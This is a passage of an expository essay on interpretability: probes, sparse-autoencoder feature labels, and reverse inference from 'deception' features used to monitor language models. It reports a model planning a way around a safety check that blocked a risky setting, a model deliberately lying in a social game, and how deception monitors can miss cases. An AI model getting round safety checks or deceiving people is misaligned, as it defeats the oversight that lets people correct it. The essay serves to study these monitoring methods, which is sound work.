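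A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe could have reached its high score largely by memorizing words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on parts of speech.

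*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. In any case, selectivity only helps to show whether the activations carry the information, not whether the model uses it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a particular piece of information was useless for the task. In one version, the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. For models trained on the same amount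 of ordinary data, accuracy was 80% to 83%.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, which earlier training had already shaped. With random initial embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again about the same whether or not tense varied in training. The automatic labels used to sort the data by tense matched the reference labels only 89% of the time, but Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task without this problem. A model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, while the letter c appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, though less well in smaller models. A network with spare capacity may retain information that it doesn't need for its task.

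Removing information is a more direct test of use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text around them. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and repeated both steps until a new probe did no better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words from its last layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

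| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries from BERT's activations with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last one. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample.

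In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%, and removing phrase boundaries lowered it by about a point. The procedure could also remove much more than the information it targeted. For grammatical relations between words, it deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and prediction accuracy fell to 7%. But deleting 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12%, so most of that drop is weak evidence about whether BERT uses grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, random deletions did more damage than the original procedure. This did not happen with two more precise removal methods.

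### Recent results on larger models

By 2026, researchers widely accepted that being able to decode information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it, and they had begun to study which probes find directions that a model uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, an openly available language model. To test a probe, they took two people born in different decades and replaced the first person's value along the probe's direction with the second person's. If the model used that direction, its answer should have moved toward the second person's decade.

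An ordinary least-squares probe fitted its data best, with an error of 0.07 on a scale where always guessing the average gives 1. But swapping values along its direction left the model's answers as far from the second person's decade as they were without the swap, with a squared error of 13.7. A ridge regression probe, which penalizes large weights, had a higher prediction error of 0.25, but swapping along its direction cut the squared error to 7.1. Swapping along a direction trained specifically to change the answer cut it to 6.4.

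The penalty matters because of how the weights depend on variance. Along axes on which the activations are uncorrelated, a probe's weight on each axis is

w = c / (v + p)

where c is the axis's covariance with the birth year, v is its variance, and p is proportional to the penalty. Suppose one axis has v = 4 and c = 1, while another hardly varies, with v = 0.0001 and c = 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the quiet axis. With p = 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.001. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which is the pattern from the previous section. In Llama, however, an intermediate penalty worked best.

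Testing on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the unpenalized probe's error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the penalized one. It would not have done so in the small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied. There the unpenalized probe was about ten times as accurate on new data as the penalized one, but its direction still had almost no effect on the output. One reason is that activations barely vary along that direction, so a swap changes them very little. A larger change might affect the output, but the differences that occur naturally do not. The evidence covers one language model and one numerical property, and even the best direction gave only partial control.

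A probe can also pick up a mixture of used and unused information. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a direction in Gemma-2-9B that separates true from false statements almost perfectly. The model was told to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". Removing the whole direction changed 18% of its answers, so the direction mattered. The team then used a sparse autoencoder to find features related to the direction. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe changed only about 6% of answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both alignment with the probe and estimated influence on the output changed 12%, while removing random features changed about 1%.

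Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. In a test with 800 statements, the removal changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features therefore influence the model's answers, but Tiwari and colleagues do not claim that these features produce the deception.

### What decodability is good for

If a linear decoder works on new data, later layers could use at least the information it decodes, though they may not. A neuron that receives enough of the same activity could extract that information in a single step. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that neuroscientists sometimes call such information "explicit".

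A linear probe's accuracy doesn't set a maximum on the information a model can use, because the probe can miss things. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use information if a probe for it performs at chance, but that would be true only if no possible decoder could do better. Suppose two units each take the value 1 or −1 at random, and the property is whether their signs agree. No weighted sum of the two units correlates with the property, yet a small network can compute it easily. Something similar may happen in practice. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but replacing the activations had no effect.

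A model can also get the same information from another position. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained a probe to predict which animal a language model would name from the activations at the end of a prompt. It then replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The model generally switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. It could still use the earlier words of its original prompt, so a probe at one position cannot show all the information available to the model.

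Sometimes the finding is that a model encodes information it doesn't use. *Inside-Out* (2025) finds that language models consistently encode more facts internally than they express. In an extreme case, a model encodes an answer perfectly but is unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. A working decoder is enough to recover that answer, whether or not the model uses the same information when it writes.

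## Do a feature's strongest examples show what it responds to?

To label a feature, researchers start with the feature and look for the concept it matches, whereas with a probe they start with a concept and look for it in the activations. They usually base the label on a list of the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. But people then use the label to describe everything the feature responds to, which is a much broader claim than the list supports.

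### From a corpus to a label

A feature's strongest examples are usually the 10 or 15 passages from a large corpus in which it reaches its highest values. A person or a language model guesses what these passages have in common, and that guess becomes the feature's label. Another language model then uses only the label to predict where the feature will fire in other texts. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

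Some pipelines show the labeling model more than the top passages. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that samples documents from the feature's whole range of activations. The choice matters because the top of the range can be unrepresentative. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 texts, 2,000 of which contain an apology, and a feature's values are distributed like this:

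| Feature's value | Texts | Texts with an apology |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 to 8 | 180 | 90 |
| Above 0 and below 4 | 800 | 90 |
| 0 | 99,000 | 1,800 |

The label "apologies" fits all 20 of the strongest examples, but only 200 of the 1,000 texts that activate the feature contain an apology, and the feature activates on only 200 of the 2,000 apologies. The other 980 texts activate the feature more weakly, but together they account for about 94% of its total activation if we take the middle of each range as the typical value.

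Whether a score reveals these problems depends on the test texts. Suppose a test uses the five strongest examples and five random texts. The label is right about the strongest five. It is also right about 97.4% of random texts, because most contain no apology and do not activate the feature. So it gets all ten right in about 88% of such tests.

A better test would draw 50 texts at random from those that excite the feature and 50 from those that don't. The label is right for about 20% of the first group and 98% of the second, so its accuracy is 59%. But this test can also mislead, because the label would score 99% even if only 200 of the 2,000 apologies, and no other texts, excited the feature. Only about one in 55 of the texts that don't excite it would contain an apology. To find out that the feature misses most apologies, someone has to collect apologies and check how many excite it.

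### Early warnings from BERT and GPT-2

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, sorted more than 600,000 sentences from four collections by how strongly they activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone using only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear and confident label.

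Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets of sentences that lay furthest along a random direction in activation space, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A clear theme among a direction's top examples is therefore no evidence that the direction is special to the network.

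Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to annotator error but mostly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to be close together and share a theme. The four collections also occupy different regions of the activation space, so each has different sentences furthest out. This explanation doesn't apply directly to SAE features, which are inactive on most texts, whereas every sentence has some position along every direction in BERT. But the advice to check a label on more than one collection applies equally to SAE features.

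Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the whole procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, from the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the neuron's value at every token of other excerpts, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but warned that even these might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they only describe a correlation.

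Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of the labels that scored 0.8 or more in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They had a language model write sentences containing words that fit each label, and they searched a corpus for other words that made the neuron fire. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the words that made the neurons fire. For example, a "days of the week" neuron did not fire on one instance of "Thursday" but fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, those with higher scores did not do better in the audit (the correlation was −0.1).

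The original score came from ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001", but the score would usually miss this error because five random excerpts will almost never include a "2001".

### Features that miss texts like their own examples

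A prediction can fail because the label is inaccurate or because the feature itself responds erratically. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these causes by testing features without labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

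They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were fair tests, people compared 62 passages that the features didn't fire on with the original examples. They rated 79% indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that the features did fire on.

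About 6% of the well-labeled features had poor sensitivity, a real but limited problem. The figure may be too low for the SAE as a whole, because the team had to exclude 79% of the features it sampled. Some fired too rarely to provide 15 examples, and others stopped firing when the team shortened their examples. One known cause of poor sensitivity is absorption. SAE training favors few active features, so a "math" feature may not fire on algebra if a separate "algebra" feature fires instead.

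Another cause is how SAEs select features. In a TopK SAE, only the k features with the highest scores can be active at once. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained such SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often features that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase. For rare features, this rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, although the SAE's reconstructions improved. With a larger k, more features have nearly equal scores at the cutoff, and a slight change in wording can reorder them. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A feature may therefore fail to fire on a paraphrase because of the SAE's selection rule, even if the model represents the two texts almost identically. An extra training objective that stabilizes the order raised the sensitivity of rare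 features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, changed the language as well as the wording, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian has two alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so the same sentence can be written in either without changing the words. Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B whose labels described a topic and that fired at the end of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

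| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gap between Serbian and the other languages is partly due to how the features were selected, since every feature had already fired on that sentence's content in English and Russian. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets. In layer 53, features missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin letters. One feature labeled "political leaders" missed a sentence about Hu Jintao only in Cyrillic. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text most common in training. A related feature might fire in place of the missing one, so the model hasn't necessarily lost the content. But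 someone monitoring a "deception" feature couldn't tell from its label that it works less well in some languages.

### Good scores where there is little to find

Even if a label fits a feature, the network may not have learned to compute that feature. One control is to label the features of a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of the Pythia language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and labeled the features. To score a label, they marked tokens in passages and asked a language model which markings were correct. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the random and trained versions had similar scores. In smaller models, the trained versions had a clearer advantage.

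This can happen because a random network, although it has learned nothing, still computes a fixed function, so the same word tends to produce similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on "watermelon", and the label "the word watermelon" will be correct. Another control supports this explanation. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that no word had a consistent representation, the scores fell almost to chance.

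However, the label scores did not reflect a difference between the features of the trained and random networks. Each feature's strongest activations tended to fall on one or a few tokens in the random networks, but were spread over more tokens in the trained ones. In the trained networks, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE but left the language model intact. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. In one baseline, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A language model labeled each feature from up to 15 of its top passages,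 then used the label to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature, where half did and half did not. The predictions were right 87% of the time for this baseline and 90% for ordinary SAEs.

This baseline, however, is less random than it sounds. Its encoder was trained, and a label describes when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder. The decoder could also learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a baseline with a random, frozen encoder, which is closer to a true null control for labels. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Random firing patterns therefore yield some convincing labels, but their scores differ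 from those of learned patterns much more than the main comparison suggests.

The same paper tested SAEs on artificial activations, where the true features are known. Each activation was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 feature directions, some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In a simpler version with equally common features, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while the other three recovered almost none. An SAE can thus reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions. Nobody knows how often this happens in language models, because there is no list of their true features.

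Label scores also can't be used to tell whether a second SAE would find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the large-data SAE rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Label scores did not consistently improve with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less.

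These null results mean that a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found the variables the network uses, or even that the network has learned anything. They don't mean that the labels are false or that features from trained networks are artifacts. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both say they are criticizing the measurements, not claiming that SAEs fail to find real features. A "watermelon" feature in a random network does respond to watermelon, but it would be a mistake to treat it as something the network learned in training.

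### Labels that survive counterexamples

Bad labels can be tested and revised. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples to its own labels, then revised the labels after seeing how the neuron actually responded. In later systems, AI agents repeat this process. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started with four candidate labels per feature. Its agent wrote texts that should activate the feature if a label was correct, measured the response, and accepted, revised or rejected the label.

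One feature had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no response, and narrowed the label to "can't". Across ten features in each of four layers of three language models, the average score for writing new texts that activate the feature rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's labels to 0.59 with the agent's. The average score for predicting activations in existing texts rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. One would expect this if many of the old labels were too broad, since a corpus contains few texts that would expose the problem, while an agent can write them on purpose.

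In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored their agent's labels on how well they identify both texts that excite the feature and near misses, which are closely related texts that don't. A label that does well on only one of these gets a low score. On 100 features, revision raised the average score from 82.1% to 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for the SAGE system. The comparison somewhat favors the new agent, because it used the same score to guide its revisions. The agent could also start without a corpus, by putting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template and checking which ones excited the feature. Those labels started lower, at 72.7%, but reached 88.5%. This avoids the problem with neuron 221, whose apparent meaning depended on the collection of texts, but a short template can't reveal a feature that needs a long context.

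Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent write up to four revisions of each feature's original label. They tested each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. A revision ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote the labels. This is weak evidence that revising helps, because with four revisions, one of them would rank first 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good. The individual cases are better evidence. In one, the original label described expressions of knowledge about technology, and the revisions added that the text had to be informal French. In another, code and scientific prose remained equally good explanations, so the agent reported that the feature had several meanings.

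Revising a label improves its match with the feature, often by making the label narrower. The feature itself doesn't change, so it will still fail to respond to "won't" and "don't" after the label no longer includes them. An agent should also do well on a random network, where no counterexample it could write would disprove the label "the word watermelon".

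## When a labeled feature fires, is the labeled concept present?

A good label predicts when a feature will fire. People reason in the opposite direction when they use labels to interpret a model. If the "guilt" feature fires, they conclude that the model's processing involves guilt. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference and have argued about it for two decades.

### Poldrack's argument

Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), complained of an "epidemic" of inferring mental processes from brain activity in brain-imaging papers. The reasoning is that if a task activates brain area Z, and area Z was active in other studies when people used mental process X, then the task engages process X. In one of his examples, researchers scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, an area associated with reward, while pups suckled than after doses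 of cocaine. They concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

This reasoning affirms the consequent. "If it rained, the grass is wet; the grass is wet; therefore it rained" fails because a sprinkler would also wet the grass. The argument about the brain would be valid if area Z were active only during process X, but most areas take part in several processes. Still, wet grass is some evidence of rain, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

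odds of X after seeing Z = odds of X before × P(Z active | X) / P(Z active | not X)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. It measures the area's selectivity, which is how much more often the area is active when the process is occurring than when it isn't.

Poldrack estimated this ratio for language and Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe traditionally linked to speech. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted activity within a 20 mm cube.

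| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.10% | 8.46% |

The likelihood ratio is 19.10/8.46, or about 2.3. Someone who thought a task was as likely to involve language as not should raise that probability from 0.5 to only 0.69 on seeing the area active. By a convention that Poldrack cites, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and above 10 is strong. Inactivity is even weaker evidence, with a ratio of about 0.88, which lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.47.

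The evidence was also weaker when the area was larger. With a 4 mm cube around the same point, the ratio was 4.5, which would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.82. With a 40 mm cube, the ratio was 1.7, which would raise it to only 0.63. Researchers often equate Broca's area with a region about as large as a 28 mm cube, which probably makes many published inferences from it weak.

These figures depend on how BrainMap classifies studies. It records whether a comparison was about language, but the inference is about whether people were using language in their heads. For example, someone doing a memory task may silently repeat the words, and the database would count this as activity without language.

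Poldrack thought neuroscientists could still use reverse inference. They can strengthen it by looking for more selective brain areas, or by using other evidence to start from a higher prior probability. For example, researchers studying moral dilemmas inferred emotion from brain activity, but they also found a pattern in people's response times that suggested emotional conflict.

### A "deception" feature

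The same calculation applies to a feature in a language model. In an invented example, a feature labeled "deception" fires on 90% of deceptive passages and 2% of all others. Its likelihood ratio is 45, far higher than that of Broca's area. But the probability that a passage is deceptive when the feature fires also depends on how common deception is. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 passages.

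| Share of passages that are deceptive | Firings on deceptive passages | Firings on other passages | Chance that a firing means deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

If half the test passages were deceptive, the feature would seem almost perfectly reliable. In ordinary use, where perhaps 1% of passages are deceptive, more than two-thirds of its firings would be false alarms. For 90% of those firings to be correct, it would have to fire on no more than about 0.1% of non-deceptive passages.

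The feature would still be useful for choosing which passages to read. At a base rate of 1%, someone who read the 288 flagged passages would find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. But a single firing would not prove that the model was being deceptive.

Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview during training worked partly like such a filter. The threshold was set at the 99th percentile, so each feature should flag about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set, whatever they contain. If one transcript in 1,000 showed the behavior of interest and the feature caught every case, only about 9% of flagged transcripts would be real cases, which is why the sorting and manual review that followed are essential.

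People also draw conclusions from features that don't fire. Mythos Preview once wrote a database search that was too broad and returned an answer it was not supposed to see. No concerning features were active as it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that this was an accident. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the features fail to fire when the concept is present. If the invented deception feature doesn't fire, the odds of deception fall to about a tenth of what they were. If it fired on only half of deceptive passages, its silence would only halve the odds. Features often fail to fire on texts that fit their labels, so silence can be weak evidence.

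"Deception is present" is also ambiguous. The feature might fire because the model is deceiving someone, reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. Each possibility needs its own likelihood ratio, and the feature might respond equally to all three. In another Mythos Preview episode, a safety check blocked a risky setting and the model planned a way around the block. Features labeled with evasion, secrecy and policy violation activated, but Anthropic's activation verbalizer described the model as considering its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

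### What counts as the absence of a concept

A likelihood ratio compares how often a feature fires on passages that contain the concept and on passages that don't, so it depends on which passages are chosen for the second group. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which researchers have often called reasoning features. But written reasoning is full of words such as "wait" and "but", so a feature that only detects "wait" would also be much more active on it. Such a feature might fire on 80% of reasoning texts and 2% of ordinary ones, for a ratio of 40. If both groups included only texts containing "wait", the ratio would be 1.

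For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the team picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into non-reasoning text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the others, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No feature met all the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

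Ma and colleagues suggest that SAE training favors such cue words because it penalizes the use of many features at once. In a simplified version of their argument, an activation has a component of 3 along a "wait" direction. The part of the activation that represents reasoning has the same overall magnitude, but it varies from text to text, so it is spread over 100 directions with a component of 0.3 along each. A standard sparsity penalty shrinks every component by a fixed amount, say 0.5, and sets anything smaller to zero. This reduces the cue's component to 2.5 and sets all 100 reasoning components to zero.

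This model explains how a feature that appears to track reasoning could arise in a network that does reason, but it leaves out most of what happens in SAE training. The criteria are also strict, since a counterexample that a language model wrote deliberately is enough to show that a feature isn't specific to reasoning. Such texts may be rare in ordinary use, where the feature could still have a high likelihood ratio.

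### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Feature labels have played a part in the debate over whether language models are conscious. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. While it answered, they raised or lowered features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they lowered several of these features together, and in 16% when they raised them.

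Berg and colleagues argue that if the model were only playing a role to please the user, raising the role-play and deception features should have increased its claims of consciousness, but it reduced them. They write that this result, taken at face value, implies that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They don't claim that the model is conscious, and they acknowledge that it could be imitating human descriptions of experience without internally treating this as role-play.

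The experiment shows that changing the features changes the answers, which watching them fire could not show. But the conclusion about honesty still depends on the labels being correct. If the feature labeled "deception" had some other role, the same results would not be evidence of whether the model was sincere.

Berg and colleagues defend the labels with several results. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, the model scored 44% with the features lowered and 20% with them raised. It scored higher with them lowered in 28 of 29 categories. The same changes had little effect on the model's willingness to produce violent or sexual content, so the changes didn't simply switch off its safety training. They also produced no claims of experience after control prompts, including one that asked for ideas about consciousness.

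The TruthfulQA result is good evidence that the features affect more than talk about consciousness. It is weaker evidence that they represent deception, because a model can repeat a misconception without deceiving anyone. The gap in scores between lowering and raising the features could also appear if raising them just made the model's answers worse.

Other evidence casts doubt on the labels. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), released a month before that paper, placed 38 models in a social game they could win by lying about which side they were on. Every model lied at least once. Several features of a Gemma model with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies. The team also changed more than 100 deception-related features. One of these, in Llama 3.3 70B, was labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", a label that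 also appears among Berg and colleagues' features. The model kept lying whether they turned this feature all the way up or all the way down. They could, however, stop the model from mentioning bananas by using a feature for bananas.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they ran only 2 to 30 games per model. Their results are also compatible with those of Berg and colleagues, because a feature could influence answers about misconceptions or consciousness without controlling lies in a game, in which case "deception" is too broad a label for it.

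Anthropic's experiments on Mythos Preview undermine another step in the argument, that raising a feature produces more of what its label describes. Raising a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" made the model search much less for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have, often because it stopped and refused. Lowering the feature also reduced the search, but then the model just did the task in ordinary ways. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness. If deception features in Llama work like this, raising them could make the model more cautious about claiming to be conscious, whether or not the claim was sincere.

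Researchers can instead choose features by their effects and ignore the labels. In a test from *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), a model either revealed a secret key or concealed it. The researchers changed individual features and kept the 112 that switched the outcome. This avoids bad labels, but what counts as a "deception" feature now depends on the task. A feature that only made the model more willing to repeat a string of characters would also be kept.

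### More studies and better comparisons

After 2006, neuroscientists tried to measure selectivity with much larger collections of data. NeuroSynth, an online platform, draws on more than 14,000 studies and uses the words that appear often in a paper as a stand-in for the mental processes studied. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used NeuroSynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which many tasks activate, is selective for pain.

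Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, recount the dispute that followed. Tal Yarkoni, who created NeuroSynth, objected that the argument relied largely on comparing pain with just three other groups of terms. It also ranked the terms by a statistic that measures how certain an association is, not how strong. Another problem is that NeuroSynth gives every term a prior probability of 0.5, although pain appears in 3.5% of the studies and memory in 16%.

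The choice of prior can change which explanation is more probable. Suppose the area were active 3 times as often in studies of pain as in other studies, and 1.5 times as often in studies of memory. Activity would then raise the probability of pain from 3.5% to 10% and that of memory from 16% to 22%. The activity is stronger evidence for pain, but memory remains more probable. Calzavarini and Cevolani point out that neuroscientists judge explanations both by strength of evidence and by probability, without discussing how the two standards differ.

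The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed in 2014 to drop the priors and use only the likelihoods. An activation then favors one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. On this view, an activation of the invented deception feature favors deception over ordinary text by 45 to 1, whether deception is common or rare. This is a sound defense of reverse inference as comparative evidence, but someone monitoring a model can't tell from the ratio how many of the feature's activations involve deception. The ratio also depends on which alternative deception is compared with. If the feature fires just as often on stories about liars, its activation doesn't favor deception over such stories.

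Another remedy is to train a decoder on many kinds of tasks at once. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) combined brain scans of 837 people from 30 studies, which covered 196 experimental conditions. The decoder could identify what a task involved even in studies it had not been trained on, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of particular experiments.

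The decoder could assign only about 20 terms, such as "faces", "digits", "left hand" and "language", because each term had to occur in several studies. Varoquaux and colleagues also explain why a simple decoder for "right hand" mislabels left-hand movements as "right hand". Most of the other tasks in its training data don't involve the hands, so it learns to detect hand movements in general. They dealt with this by also training decoders to separate closely related terms, such as the two hands, but that works only for alternatives that someone has thought to include.

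### Prediction without explanation

Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan argue that decoders solve the problem of reverse inference. A decoder uses a whole pattern of activity instead of one area, and researchers can train and test it within the same experiment. They therefore don't need to assume that each area has a single function.

Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, replies that this treats two kinds of reverse inference as one. Predictive reverse inference requires only that brain activity reliably indicates a mental process, while functional reverse inference also requires that the activity carries out the process. If one brain area produces pain and a second becomes active as a result, a decoder can predict pain equally well from either. Weiskopf compares the second area to a biomarker, a measurable sign of a disease that need not be one of its causes. He writes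 that a brain signature of deception could be good enough to use in court without being part of how people form an intention to deceive.

Decoders find such signs in much of the brain. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* mentions a study that could decode whether a person was processing rewards and punishments from 30% of the small cubes that make up a brain scan. It is hard to believe that all of those areas do the processing. The most accurate decoder may be the least informative about which areas matter. In one study the paper cites, the settings that gave about 72% accuracy produced maps of the decoder's weights that were not reproducible at all. Other settings gave more reproducible maps, but accuracy fell to 50%.

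A labeled feature can be useful in the same limited way. If a "deception" feature has a high likelihood ratio on realistic text, it can serve as an alarm even if later layers ignore it. But a high ratio is evidence only that the feature carries information about deception, not that it is part of how the model deceives.

### The list of concepts

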